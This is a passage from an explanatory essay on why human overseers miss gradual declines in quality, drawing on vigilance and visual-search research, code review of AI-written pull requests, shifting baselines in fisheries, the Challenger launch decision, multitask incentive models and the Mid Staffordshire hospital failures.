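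The effect persisted when the researchers added a trend line to the temperature graph and when they used records from five real lakes. To test whether people were just sadder about losing a skating season than about higher temperatures, they replaced "froze" and "did not freeze" with labels about temperature. This weakened the effect only when the trend was unclear.

An overseer could use the same idea by recording whether each case met a fixed standard, alongside the average score. This yes-or-no record should not replace the score, because it loses information. If scores follow a normal distribution and the standard sits at the old average, the record keeps only about 64% of the evidence of a small drop. When false alarms are very rare, a CUSUM chart based on the record would take about 57% longer to detect the drop than one based on the scores. The record can also make a gradual decline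 look like a sudden break, which can send investigators looking for an event that never happened.

### From seconds of vision to months of service

The picture experiments lasted seconds, so some of their findings can't apply to a service that deteriorates over months. The precise memory that Frey and colleagues found after a grey screen is short-lived, so a customer has only a coarse, lasting memory of last year's service, with months of other experience in between. That should make slow declines in service harder to notice than slow changes in a picture. Customers also aren't looking for a change, unlike nearly all the participants in these experiments.

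In other ways, customers are better placed than laboratory observers to notice change. A laboratory change stops after a few seconds at a size the experimenter has chosen, but a service can keep getting worse until even people who remember it only roughly notice. Customers and overseers also see a service at intervals, which is more like the blank-screen condition than the dissolve. Observers found colour changes somewhat more often in the blank-screen condition, perhaps because they knew they had to remember the original. An organization can also keep old recordings, letters or samples of its work, so that people don't have to rely on memory.

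The graph experiments are closer in subject, but their participants saw 80 years of data in one sitting and did not have to remember earlier years. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, since people experience real change bit by bit. They also cite a Florida survey that covers a more realistic span. Many residents did not detect that temperatures had risen over five years, and their political affiliation and personal beliefs influenced their sense of risk more than the actual change did. Weather varies a great deal from day to day, as service does, so the survey is probably a better guide to an overseer's situation than a cartoon that changes colour.

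Even when very few people notice a decline, it may not go entirely unnoticed. In the second experiment by Frey and colleagues, at most 14 of the 417 people, or about 3.4%, noticed the slow colour change. At that rate, about 340 of a service's 10,000 customers would notice a decline and could report it. Such reports were also trustworthy in the experiment, since none of the 308 other people who watched videos without a slow colour change reported one. Customers of a real service are unlikely to be so reliable, because quality varies from week to week and some will mistake a bad week for a decline.

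## What overseers miss because they are looking elsewhere

Overseers miss some declines that anyone looking in the right place would see. They may have been watching for too long or looking for something else. They may also find problems so rarely that they stop expecting any, or rely on a machine that is usually right.

### Attention over a long watch

During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines, and the longer they watched, the more they missed. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. Shalev describes Mackworth's test in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. People watched a pointer move around a blank dial, one step per second, and reported whenever it skipped a step. It skipped 12 times in 20 minutes, or once in every 100 movements.

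Detection fell by about 10% within half an hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies chapter on the crews of armoured vehicles. Psychologists call this decline the *vigilance decrement*. In most later experiments it was complete after 20 to 35 minutes.

Observers who took a half-hour break after their first half hour recovered fully. A phone call encouraging them to try harder also sharply improved their performance, but telling them to be on high alert at a certain time did nothing. In *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of research, Klein and Feltmate (2025) treat the call as an interruption and report that urging people to be attentive had no effect. If they are right, the call helped because it broke the monotony, and its message was irrelevant.

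Researchers still disagree about what declines. An observer who reports fewer signals may be seeing less, or may have become less willing to report a doubtful one. *Signal detection theory* separates these two possibilities. *Sensitivity* is how well an observer can tell signals from everything else, and the *criterion* is how much evidence the observer needs before reporting one. In 1963 one pair of researchers found that only the criterion had become stricter, while another pair found that sensitivity had fallen. Raja Parasuraman later concluded that sensitivity falls only when events come quickly and people must compare each one with a standard they remember. A 1995 analysis of 138 experimental conditions found that sensitivity fell in most of them, including many that did not fit his description.

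Critics replied that many of these losses are artefacts. A stricter criterion for reporting a signal should reduce both correct reports and false alarms, but observers in these experiments raise so few false alarms that the number can hardly fall, so the decline in correct reports looks like lost sensitivity. When researchers reanalysed one large data set with a method that avoids this problem, they found lapses, periods in which people stopped responding. Klein and Feltmate don't expect a single explanation to cover every case.

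The remedy depends on the cause. Breaks should help a reviewer whose attention lapses, but one whose criterion is too strict needs a reason to report doubtful cases. Parasuraman's condition is uncomfortably close to the job of an overseer who compares a fast stream of outputs with a remembered baseline.

### Looking for one thing and missing another

People who concentrate on a task often fail to notice something unexpected in plain view, which psychologists call *inattentional blindness*. In the best-known demonstration, viewers count basketball passes in a video, and about half don't notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the scene.

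Experience only partly protects people from missing what they aren't looking for. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) cites a simulated traffic stop in which about 58% of police trainees and a third of experienced officers missed a gun lying visibly on the car's dashboard. But in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* (Robson and Tangen, 2023), professional fingerprint analysts were more likely than novices to miss a large picture of a gorilla hidden in a fingerprint, probably because they had learned to filter out whatever didn't help them match prints. Experience seems to help people notice what their job has taught them to care about, such as a gun at a traffic stop, but not something irrelevant to it, such as a gorilla in a fingerprint.

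Instructions have a similar effect. Hults and colleagues describe a study of MRI scans from 60 patients with known lesions. Specialists doing a routine reading missed the lesions in 21 patients, or 35%. Two radiologists told to look for that kind of lesion missed them in an average of 4.5 patients, or 7.5%. Different people did the two readings, and the routine readers may have missed lesions for reasons other than inattentional blindness.

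A headline metric directs overseers' attention to what it measures. A hospital manager whose job depends on waiting times will ask about queues, read reports on queues and visit the departments where queues are longest, and may miss rushed consultations in the same corridor. Laboratory results suggest that people notice unexpected things more easily when they resemble what they are looking for. People who tracked black shapes on a screen noticed an unexpected dark grey shape more often than a light grey one, while people who tracked white shapes noticed the light grey one more often. By analogy, the manager will probably notice a new queue for blood tests sooner than a decline in how carefully doctors listen.

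Hiring smarter people probably won't solve this. Hults and colleagues cite an analysis of 74 samples that found little connection between standard measures of cognitive ability and noticing unexpected objects.

### Problems that rarely occur

Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people miss more targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts that observers missed 7% of targets when half of the searches contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Targets can be even rarer in real searches. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts the number of cancers at three or four for every 1,000 women screened in North America.

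Most of this effect comes from a stricter criterion. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the criterion shifted by about 1.8 standard deviations, and sensitivity did not reliably change. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies reported the largest effects and more than half of the eligible results lacked usable data. Radiologists and airport security officers show much the same pattern as novices.

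The stricter criterion is not foolish. In signal detection theory, sensitivity is

*d*′ = *z*(share of targets found) − *z*(share of target-free images wrongly reported)

where *z* converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Suppose an observer who misses 7% of common targets also raises a false alarm on 7% of target-free images. This makes *d*′ about 2.95. If *d*′ stays the same and misses rise to 30%, false alarms must fall to about 0.8%. In 1,000 images with ten targets, the results are:

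| Criterion | Missed targets | False alarms | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.7 | 69 | 70 |
| Strict | 3 | 7.5 | 10.5 |

The strict observer makes far fewer mistakes in total. Strictness is a good policy if all mistakes are equally bad, but not if a missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary second look. An overseer whose colleagues complain about every false alarm also has an incentive to be strict.

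Overseers may also miss a problem because it is rarer than the other problems they look for. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people who look for several kinds of target at once find the common kinds more quickly and reliably than the rare ones. A reviewer who corrects spelling all day may therefore be slow to notice a rare false claim, or miss it.

### Automation that is usually right

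*Automation complacency* means checking an automated system too little because it usually works. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes how automation turns operators from controllers into supervisors, whose main job is to notice malfunctions and unusual events. Most checks find nothing, so the next one feels like a waste of time.

Automation can also make errors rare enough for the low-prevalence effect to matter. Suppose an automated filter reduces the share of faulty items from 50% to 1%, and a human reviewer misses faults at the rates Wolfe and colleagues found. Among 1,000 items, the reviewer would miss 35 of 500 faults without the filter and 3 of 10 with it. The reviewer misses a larger share of the faults with the filter, but fewer get through, so the filter is still worth having.

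This calculation covers only faults that the filter can detect. If another ten items have lost some quality that the filter doesn't check, it removes none of them. Because it does remove most of the other faulty items, reviewers have much less reason to expect a fault and may find fewer of these ten than they did before.

### Reviewing AI-written code

Software companies keep detailed records of who checked which change, so code review is a useful place to study how people oversee AI output. Developers propose changes in *pull requests*, which colleagues can examine before merging them into the main code. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the work of 802 developers at the company between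 January 2024 and April 2026.

Each active developer wrote an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The total volume grew 3.1-fold because more developers were active, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
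| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of careful attention, and to have approved most of the extra work without it.

This looks more like overload than complacency. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Those with an AI label were just as likely to get a human review, received about 9% more comments, and took about 20% longer from first review to merging. If reviewers trusted AI too much, they would probably review and comment less, and merge faster. But the comparison can't detect whether reviewers lowered their standards for all code, and by the end of the study about 90% of pull requests had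 the AI label.

The company's simple quality indicators barely moved. Developers merged 91% of pull requests at first and 85% later, which He and colleagues call a slight drift. The share of pull requests that *reverted*, or undid, an earlier change fell slightly.

A steady merge rate is weak evidence of quality, because reviewers decide what gets merged. If they become more lenient, bad changes pass and the merge rate stays high. Reverts are better evidence, since a wave of broken features would probably force developers to undo many changes. But developers can revert a faulty change only if someone discovers the fault. If 100 changes contain four serious faults and people discover half of them, developers revert two changes. If there are eight faults and people discover only a quarter, developers still revert two. Developers also don't usually revert code just because it will be hard to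 understand next year.

He and his colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they cannot rule out slower harm. One reason for caution is that, at April 2026 levels of AI use, they estimate each developer produced 2.6 times as many bug fixes but only 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. They couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones. They found no sign that developers were especially likely to open a bug fix within two weeks of merging AI-labelled code.

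Other repositories give a mixed picture:

- *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged pull requests by people working with AI in open-source projects got no review or comment from anyone but their author.
- *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the median project merged almost nothing without review, whether the author was a person or an AI agent.
- *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that people merged agents' pull requests faster than human ones, although those from four of the five agents drew more comments.
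- *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that reviewers were writing fewer comments per thousand lines of code. In the more active repositories, they also reviewed AI-written pull requests somewhat less often, typically by 8 percentage points.

Part of the disagreement between the first two may come from how they count. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* calculates a rate for each project before combining them, so a few very busy projects can't dominate the result. It also suggests that skipping review can be sensible. In projects that sometimes skip it, 69% of agents' changes to tests went in without review, compared with 25% of their bug fixes, so maintainers seem to save their attention for riskier changes.

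All of this evidence is observational. To separate overload from complacency, researchers would have to give reviewers different amounts of AI-written code with known numbers of faults, and count how many they find. The visual-search experiments did vary how often targets appeared, but reading code takes much longer than scanning a picture, so the effect may be smaller or larger in code review.

### What restores detection

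Training can prevent the vigilance decrement in some tasks. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites an experiment in which people practised for several hundred trials, until detection became automatic, and then performed steadily throughout a watch. Practice with frequent signals also helps people detect rare ones later. But Hults and colleagues warn that the benefits of training are usually specific to the task and materials, so practice at finding one kind of fault may not help much in finding another.

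Feedback reduced the decline in Mackworth's experiments, but Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every search was associated with a larger shift towards missing rare targets. This makes sense, because when targets are rare, nearly all the feedback confirms that nothing was there. People remain readier to report rare targets if they first do a short block of searches with many targets and get feedback only during that block, which is also an argument for planting test cases in ordinary work. False feedback that exaggerates misses also makes people readier to report targets, but in one mammography experiment it made observers too ready to report cancer. Rewards for finding rare targets also reduce the shift towards missing them.

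A second look catches some of the remaining misses. *Errors in visual search* found that misses of clearly visible targets may be almost entirely random. If two reviewers each independently miss 30%, together they miss only 9%. But people tend to miss the same hard-to-see targets repeatedly, and a second reviewer may well miss them too. Drawing attention to these targets reduced the misses somewhat.

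A checklist should work like the instruction to the MRI readers, by making people expect a problem they would otherwise overlook. But someone has to know about the problem to put it on the list, and the same is true of rewards, feedback and practice targets. For problems that nobody expects, Hults and colleagues suggest an additional review by people with different expectations or goals. At a company that counts merged pull requests, the reviewer could be an engineer who has to maintain the code next year and gets no credit for merging it now.

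## How a degraded state comes to seem normal

A person can examine a degraded service closely and find nothing wrong with it, because it matches what they have come to expect. The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly called this problem the *shifting baseline syndrome* in a one-page essay in 1995. He argued that fisheries scientists of each generation take the fish stocks at the start of their careers as the norm and measure later losses from there. By the time the next generation starts work, stocks have shrunk, and the smaller stocks become the new norm.

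Every scientist can measure accurately and still miss most of the loss. If a stock shrinks by 30% during each of three scientists' successive careers, each sees a 30% loss, but the stock has shrunk by 66% in total.

H. C. Dannevig, an Australian fisheries official, saw the pattern before Pauly named it. In 1903 he looked at whether fishers thought the supply of Murray cod had stayed the same or was falling, and found that their opinions changed gradually and very evenly from the youngest to the oldest (Alleway, Klein and colleagues, 2023, *The shifting baseline syndrome as a connective concept*).

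Official baselines can also start too late. In eastern Australia, researchers found that people had been fishing snapper persistently before the starting point used in stock assessments. The researchers reconstructed catches for up to 60 years before that point, and fisheries managers moved the start of their models back.

### Two kinds of forgetting

*Evidence for shifting baseline syndrome in conservation* (Papworth, Rist and colleagues, 2009) distinguishes two processes. In *generational amnesia*, young people don't know about an earlier state because they never experienced it and nobody told them. In *personal amnesia*, people lived through the change but have forgotten what things were like before it. An organization with high staff turnover can suffer from generational amnesia even if everyone's memory is perfect, and asking its longest-serving employees may be enough to reveal the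 decline. Asking them won't help with personal amnesia, because they will say that things have always been this way.

To show either process, researchers need independent evidence that the environment changed, and the changes people perceive must be consistent with that evidence. If so, generational amnesia may explain why perceptions differ by age or experience, and personal amnesia may explain why people who were there at the time believe the past was like the present. Without independent evidence, a gap between old and young could also mean that older people remember the past as better than it was.

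### Fishers and birdwatchers

In the best-known field study, researchers interviewed 108 fishers from three generations in Mexico's Gulf of California. Old fishers named about five times as many depleted species as young ones. On their best day, old fishers had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper, a large reef fish, as young fishers had on theirs. Few young fishers realized that large species had once been common.

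Older fishers have also had more days to set a record, so their best catch would probably be larger even if the stock had never changed. That is unlikely to explain a 25-fold difference. A more serious problem is that the fishers reported their catches from memory, so the interviews alone can't show how much the stock declined.

*Quantifying Species Abundance Trends in the Northern Gulf of California* turned fishers' descriptions into estimates of abundance over time, which researchers can compare with known trends. Here too, older fishers tended to see a larger decline since 1970 than younger ones. *Local knowledge and official landing data*, by Macedo, Ziveri and colleagues, combined interviews in Cabo Verde, off West Africa, with official records of the fish brought ashore. Mongabay's *Shifting baselines in Cabo Verde after 50 years of declining fish stocks* (2024) reports that catches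 around the island of Maio and the maximum size of key species have fallen steeply since the 1970s, and that young fishers and fishmongers don't fully realize how much has been lost.

Other fishers seem to judge change accurately. Zelli, Legatelois and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting baseline syndrome in the fishing community of Barcelona*, asked fishers how the abundance of six commercial species had changed and compared the answers with scientific stock assessments. They found no significant discrepancies and concluded that the syndrome was not present in this fishery. This is good evidence that working people can track a slow change in something their income depends on. But agreement with an assessment shows only that fishers remember the period it covers. If a stock had collapsed before the first assessment, the larger loss could be missing from both the assessments and the fishers' answers.

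The Barcelona result may not apply even to nearby waters. For *Fishers’ knowledge detects ecological decay in the Mediterranean Sea*, Veneroni and Fernandes interviewed 53 fishers in three northern Italian ports and did find a shifted baseline among the novices.

Studies of British birds also disagree. *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation*, which used large online questionnaires to ask the public about long-term changes in ten species, reports evidence for the syndrome. According to Anthropocene Magazine's *Is there an antidote to shifting baseline syndrome* (2020), the researchers found generational amnesia, and a few participants also showed personal amnesia, meaning they had a good idea of how common the birds were now but remembered no change. For the house sparrow and the tree pipit, older people were more likely to know about the decline and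 to support conservation. Forgetting may therefore reduce support for a remedy as well as awareness that one is needed.

*Is there evidence of shifting baseline syndrome* (2021) put similar questions to 44 professionals and volunteers who monitor or manage birds in England. Experience had no significant effect on how common they thought six species were now, had been at their peak, or should be. A sample this small can easily miss a modest effect, but according to the paper, the differences were so small that they would probably do little practical harm even if a larger sample confirmed them.

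The contrast may arise because people who work in bird monitoring can look up old counts, while most of the public have only their memories. The two studies also differ in size and methods, so this comparison can't establish the reason.

### How long unusual weather stays remarkable

Fishing surveys compare generations, but Moore, Obradovich and colleagues found that a baseline can shift within a few years (*Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, 2019). They counted the tweets about weather among 2.18 billion posted in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016.

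For each county and week, Moore and colleagues calculated how far the temperature was from the county's 1981–1990 average for that week. They did the same for that week in each of the previous 15 years. Some places and seasons had warmed since the 1980s and others had cooled, so the researchers could compare reactions to the same temperature among people who had experienced different temperatures in recent years. They adjusted for rain, cloud, humidity and the number of Twitter users.

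People tweeted more about the weather when a cold period was unusually cold or a hot, humid period was unusually hot. In cold periods, temperatures three degrees Celsius below the 1980s average drew extra tweets at first, but no longer did after recurring for more than five years in a row. People seemed to stop remarking on unusual heat even faster, but that estimate is less precise. The results for cold periods fit a baseline for normal weather that averages conditions from two to eight years earlier, with the most weight on those from two to four years earlier.

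Unusual temperatures still affected people's mood after they had stopped commenting on the weather. To check whether people had adapted, Moore and colleagues measured how positive or negative their tweets were, leaving out any that mentioned weather. Unusual temperatures still made these tweets more negative after five to ten years of continuous exposure.

People may stop tweeting about hot summers while still knowing that summers were once cooler, so the tweets don't prove that anyone forgot what the weather used to be like. They do show how long people find a change worth mentioning, which still matters to an overseer who relies on spontaneous complaints. Moore and colleagues also caution that their results cover only average temperatures, and that people may not get used to storms, floods or wildfires as easily.

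### A baseline that follows the decline

A simple model shows how a moving baseline can hide a large loss. Suppose an overseer judges a service by the *felt gap*, which is the baseline minus the current quality. After each monthly comparison, the baseline moves part of the way towards what the overseer has just seen:

new baseline = old baseline − felt gap / *M*

*M* is the length of the overseer's memory in months, or more exactly the average age of the experiences that make up the baseline. If quality falls by *b* points a month, then

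next felt gap = felt gap × (1 − 1/*M*) + *b*.

Each month the decline adds *b* to the gap, and forgetting removes a share 1/*M* of it. The gap stops growing when the two amounts are equal, which happens when

felt gap = *b* × *M*.

With a memory of six months and a decline of one point a month, the gap settles at six points. If quality and the baseline both start at 100, the overseer experiences the decline like this:

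| Month | Quality | Baseline | Felt gap | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 94 | 98.0 | 4.0 | 6 |
| 12 | 88 | 93.3 | 5.3 | 12 |
| 24 | 76 | 81.9 | 5.9 | 24 |
| 36 | 64 | 70.0 | 6.0 | 36 |

An overseer who would react to a gap of ten points never does, even though the service loses 36 points in three years. The felt gap barely changes after the first year, so the overseer may think the service is slightly disappointing but stable. A sudden ten-point drop would trigger a reaction at once, and the slow decline would eventually trigger one too if the overseer compared the service with a fixed baseline.

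The overseer does notice faster declines. At two points a month, the gap rises towards 12 and passes ten in the tenth month, after a loss of 20 points. The overseer misses any steady decline slower than about 1.7 (10/6) points a month, however long it lasts.

Random variation gives the overseer some chance of noticing the decline. If monthly readings vary around the trend with a standard deviation of two points, then once the felt gap has settled, it will exceed ten points about once every three years. But the next month will probably look better, and the overseer may conclude that the problem has gone away.

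The conclusion depends heavily on the length of memory, and six months is only an illustration. With a memory of 12 months, the overseer would react in month 21. If people's memories of services were about four years old on average, as their memories of weather seem to be, the overseer would react after 12 months and a loss of 12 points. Declines slower than about 2.5 points a year would still go unnoticed. None of the studies above measured *M* for a public service or a software product, so it is unclear which of these cases is realistic.

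Staff turnover can hide a decline even if nobody forgets anything. Suppose quality falls by four points a year, and every two years a new overseer arrives and takes the current state as the baseline. Each sees a loss of at most eight points and does nothing. After ten years, quality has fallen by 40 points.

The same arithmetic applies to Moore and colleagues' weather baseline, because for any weighted average the gap settles at the rate of change multiplied by the average age of the memories. If the climate warmed by 0.05 °C a year and the memories were four years old on average, the felt anomaly would settle at only 0.2 °C, however much the total warming grew. When Moore and colleagues applied their baseline to 40 climate simulations of a high-emissions future, the felt anomalies stayed only slightly above zero throughout the 21st century. In an average of 26% of years, the weather was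 cooler than people would have expected.

They also found that belief in climate change across US counties was related to temperatures measured against this shifting baseline, even after adjusting for the warming since the 1980s. They call this an initial result from a simple analysis, so it's weak evidence that shifting baselines change what people believe.

### The Challenger launch decision

Organizations can lower their standards even when nobody forgets them. On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Two rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets, letting hot gas escape.

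The designers had not expected hot gas to damage the O-rings in the space shuttle's booster rockets. After the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one. They tested how much erosion a ring could survive and concluded that the damage was within a safe margin. Later flights brought more damage, including soot beyond the first ring in a joint and erosion of the backup ring. Each time, the shuttle returned safely, and engineers and managers accepted a wider range of damage as normal.

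The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this process the *normalization of deviance* in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). In her account, people followed NASA's procedures for deciding whether a risk was acceptable and did not knowingly gamble with the astronauts' lives, but each decision became a precedent for the next. She also blamed the pressure to keep to the launch schedule and the way information about the joints lost detail as it moved up the organization.

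This differs from personal amnesia because the written record included both the original standard and the damage. Keeping records therefore doesn't help much if an organization treats every exception as a reason to allow the next one.

People can see some patterns in a record only by looking at all of it. The presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident found that O-rings had shown heat damage on all four flights with joint temperatures of 63 °F (17 °C) or below, but on only three of 20 warmer flights. Comparing each damaged ring only with the previous one could not have revealed this pattern.

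Critics think Vaughan's explanation places too little blame on managers. On the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, recommended waiting for warmer weather. NASA officials challenged the recommendation, and Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that Vaughan emphasized culture too much and power too little. Allan McDonald, the Thiokol manager who refused to sign the launch recommendation, wrote in his memoir *Truth, Lies, and O-Rings* (2009) that NASA had reversed the usual burden of proof by requiring engineers to show that the launch would be unsafe.

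Vaughan attributes the decision that evening to culture too. NASA expected engineers to support their recommendations with numbers, and their data on cold weather fell short. Her account seems strongest for the preceding years, when the engineers themselves accepted the damage. It explains that evening less well, because the engineers recognized the danger and people with more authority decided to go ahead.

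Investigators of the Columbia accident in 2003 found a similar history. Insulating foam had struck shuttles on many flights, and managers had come to see the strikes as a maintenance problem. But two disasters can't show how often normalization leads to harm. Organizations accept many small departures from their standards, and researchers rarely write books about the majority that never cause an accident.

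### When lower expectations are reasonable

Alleway and colleagues accept that baselines shift, but say that evidence is lacking on why whole groups shift theirs without noticing. Most of the fishing and bird studies compare people of different ages or experience at one time. Asking the same people repeatedly over many years what they remember would test personal amnesia better.

An old baseline can also be wrong. Alleway and colleagues warn about nostalgia for "pristine" landscapes that people had lived in and managed for thousands of years. A low baseline can also mislead, as when people who grew up without a species see its recovery as an invasion. Moore and colleagues note that the right reference period for a changing climate isn't obvious, and that scientists use several, from the preindustrial period to the last 30 years.

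Recent experience is often the best basis for prediction. Someone buying a winter coat should think about recent winters, not those of the 1880s. A service can also change for good reasons. Frequent mail collections matter less now that people send urgent messages by email, and an overseer who insists on the old number of collections would be defending something customers no longer need.

But a patient who correctly expects the next appointment to be rushed may still be worse off because of it, so an accurate expectation doesn't show that the care is good enough. The Twitter study suggests distinguishing harmless adjustment from an overlooked decline by checking whether the harm faded along with the surprise. If patients no longer complain about rushed appointments, the clinic could check whether they still come back with problems the doctor should have found the first time.

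## Targets met while quality falls in public services

If a government sets a target for clinic waiting times and managers' jobs depend on meeting it, the managers have good reason to press doctors to see more patients per hour. Appointments may then be rushed, because no target protects the time a doctor spends listening. Economists have a standard model of this conflict, which shows when rewarding one kind of work harms another and when it helps.

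### One rewarded task and one unrewarded task

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) consider a worker with several tasks and an employer who can measure only some of them. In earlier models the worker had one task, so pay only had to encourage effort without exposing the worker to too much risk. With several tasks, pay also affects how the worker divides attention among them. Their main example is a dispute about paying teachers according to test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking, writing and speaking in favour of the basic skills being tested.

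Here is a small version with invented numbers. A teacher spends *b* extra hours a week on basic skills, which a test measures, and *t* hours on thinking skills, which it doesn't. She cares about her pupils, so an hour of either is worth 6 to her without any bonus. The school adds a reward of α for each hour on basic skills, paid through the test results. The effort costs her

½(*b*² + *t*² + 2*kbt*).

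If *k* is positive, the tasks compete, because an hour on one makes an hour on the other more tiring. If *k* is negative, they support each other, as when pupils who read fluently are easier to teach to argue. She adds hours until another hour of either task would cost her as much as it brings:

6 + α = *b* + *kt*  and  6 = *t* + *kb*.

The table gives her hours on basic skills, followed by her hours on thinking skills.

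| Reward (α) | Tasks compete (*k* = 0.5) | Tasks don't interact (*k* = 0) | Tasks support each other (*k* = −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 and 4 | 6 and 6 | 12 and 12 |
| 3 | 8 and 2 | 9 and 6 | 16 and 14 |
| 6 | 12 and 0 | 12 and 6 | 20 and 16 |

When teaching basic skills and teaching thinking skills compete, the reward raises the teacher's total hours from 8 to 12, but she stops teaching thinking skills. A head teacher who looks at effort and test scores sees nothing wrong, because the teacher is working harder and her pupils are better at basic skills. When the two tasks support each other, the same reward increases both.

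Holmstrom and Milgrom also derive how strong the reward should be. If an extra hour is worth *B*₁ to the school when she spends it on basic skills and *B*₂ when she spends it on thinking skills, their formula becomes, for this example,

α = (*B*₁ − *kB*₂) / (1 + *r*σ²(1 − *k*²))

where σ² is the random error in the test results and *r* is the teacher's aversion to risk. Noisy tests call for weaker rewards, as they would with a single task. The new part is the *kB*₂ in the numerator. If *k* is 0.5 and the two kinds of hour are equally valuable, the reward should be at most half of what an hour on basic skills is worth. If an hour on thinking skills is more than twice as valuable, the best reward is negative, even if the test is perfectly accurate. If *k* is −0.5, the school should reward basic skills more strongly than it would for their own sake.

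In a more extreme version, any reward for the measured task is harmful. A homeowner hires a builder and can measure whether the job finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail. For a fixed fee, the builder will willingly do a certain amount of work and doesn't mind how it is split between speed and care. Even a tiny bonus for punctuality makes an hour spent on speed pay better than an hour spent on care, so the builder spends every hour on speed. If a careless job is worth nothing to the homeowner, a fixed fee is best. This result holds only if effort is perfectly interchangeable between the tasks, which is rarely quite true, and in the teacher's case the shift is gradual.

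One remedy is to give the measurable tasks to one worker and the others to someone else, so that a strong reward for the measurable tasks can't draw effort away from the rest. Schools can sometimes do this, but it is harder in an emergency department, where the same doctor has to be both quick and careful with the same patient. The employer in the model also knows that the unmeasured task exists and how much it is worth, but hospital boards often don't. The human in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's protocol has a similar advantage to the employer, because they see every attribute.

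### What managers at Mid Staffordshire attended to

The Mid Staffordshire trust, part of the English National Health Service (NHS), ran hospitals in Stafford and Cannock. The main evidence about its failures comes from the Healthcare Commission, England's health-care regulator at the time, and from the lawyer Robert Francis. The Commission published its *Investigation into Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust* in 2009. *Independent Inquiry into care provided by Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust* (Francis, 2010) covers January 2005 to March 2009. Francis then chaired a second inquiry, which reported in 2013 on why outside bodies had failed to act.

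In 2006/07 the trust wanted to balance its books and become a foundation trust, a status that gives an NHS organization more independence. It set out to save £10 million, about 8% of its turnover, and cut more than 150 posts. Between 2005 and 2008 it also closed over 100 beds, or 18% of the total. The Healthcare Commission found that the trust already had comparatively few staff before these cuts. A new director of nursing saw the need for a staffing review in December 2006, but the trust didn't complete one until March 2008. The review showed that the hospital had been short of nurses when it cut their numbers. By then the trust had declared a surplus and, in February 2008, become a foundation trust.

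The emergency department also had to see patients and move them on within four hours. Staff told Francis that they feared losing their jobs if they missed this target. The Healthcare Commission describes how the department met it:

- Doctors left seriously ill patients to treat people with minor ailments who were close to the limit.
- Junior doctors had to make hurried decisions without advice from senior colleagues.
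- Staff moved patients to another area to "stop the clock", although nobody was assigned to look after them there.

Francis also found persuasive evidence of attempts to fabricate records. In the model's terms, the department had too few hours for both speed and care, and staff had much more to fear from being slow than from giving poor care.

Many of the failures were in basic nursing. Of the 33 cases in which Francis heard oral evidence, 22 involved serious concerns about help with the toilet or incontinence. Staff left patients in soiled sheets, and some families took the sheets home to wash. About half of the patients and families who gave oral evidence described problems with food and drink, such as meals that staff put out of reach and later took away untouched. These witnesses were not a random sample. Francis heard from 966 members of the public in all, and a substantial minority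 had only praise.

The targets don't explain everything that went wrong. An earlier regulator had criticized the trust's oversight of clinical care in 2002, before most of these events. The cuts made staffing worse, and the four-hour target affected which patients got the remaining staff's attention. Nobody can say how good the care would have been under different targets.

### Who raised the alarm

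Patients' relatives complained for years. Julie Bailey, whose mother died at Stafford Hospital in 2007, founded a campaign group called Cure the NHS. The trust often answered a complaint with an action plan that it did not carry out, so the same thing happened to another patient and led to another plan. The board never learned the details because its reports grouped complaints about unanswered call bells and soiled bedding into categories such as "communication" and "quality of care".

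Staff filed incident reports about low staffing, but some stopped because they got no response and believed managers discouraged such reports. A 2006 survey asked NHS staff whether they would be happy to have their own organization look after them as patients. Only 27% at Mid Staffordshire said yes, while the national figure was 42%. In a national survey of inpatients the following year, the trust was in the worst fifth on 39 of 62 questions, including whether patients felt staff treated them with respect and dignity.

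Regular surveys did measure some of the declining qualities, but managers' jobs and the trust's application for foundation status depended on other figures. Adding a measurement does little good if the people with authority over a system don't read it or have no reason to care about it.

The outside bodies relied on similar figures. The local organization that paid for the trust's services looked mainly at how many patients the trust treated and what they cost. The regional health authority accepted the trust's assurance that it was looking into its death rate. Both bodies had been formed by mergers in 2006. The Healthcare Commission said the authority lost much of its organizational memory in the merger, which is an example of generational amnesia.

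### How the trust explained the deaths away

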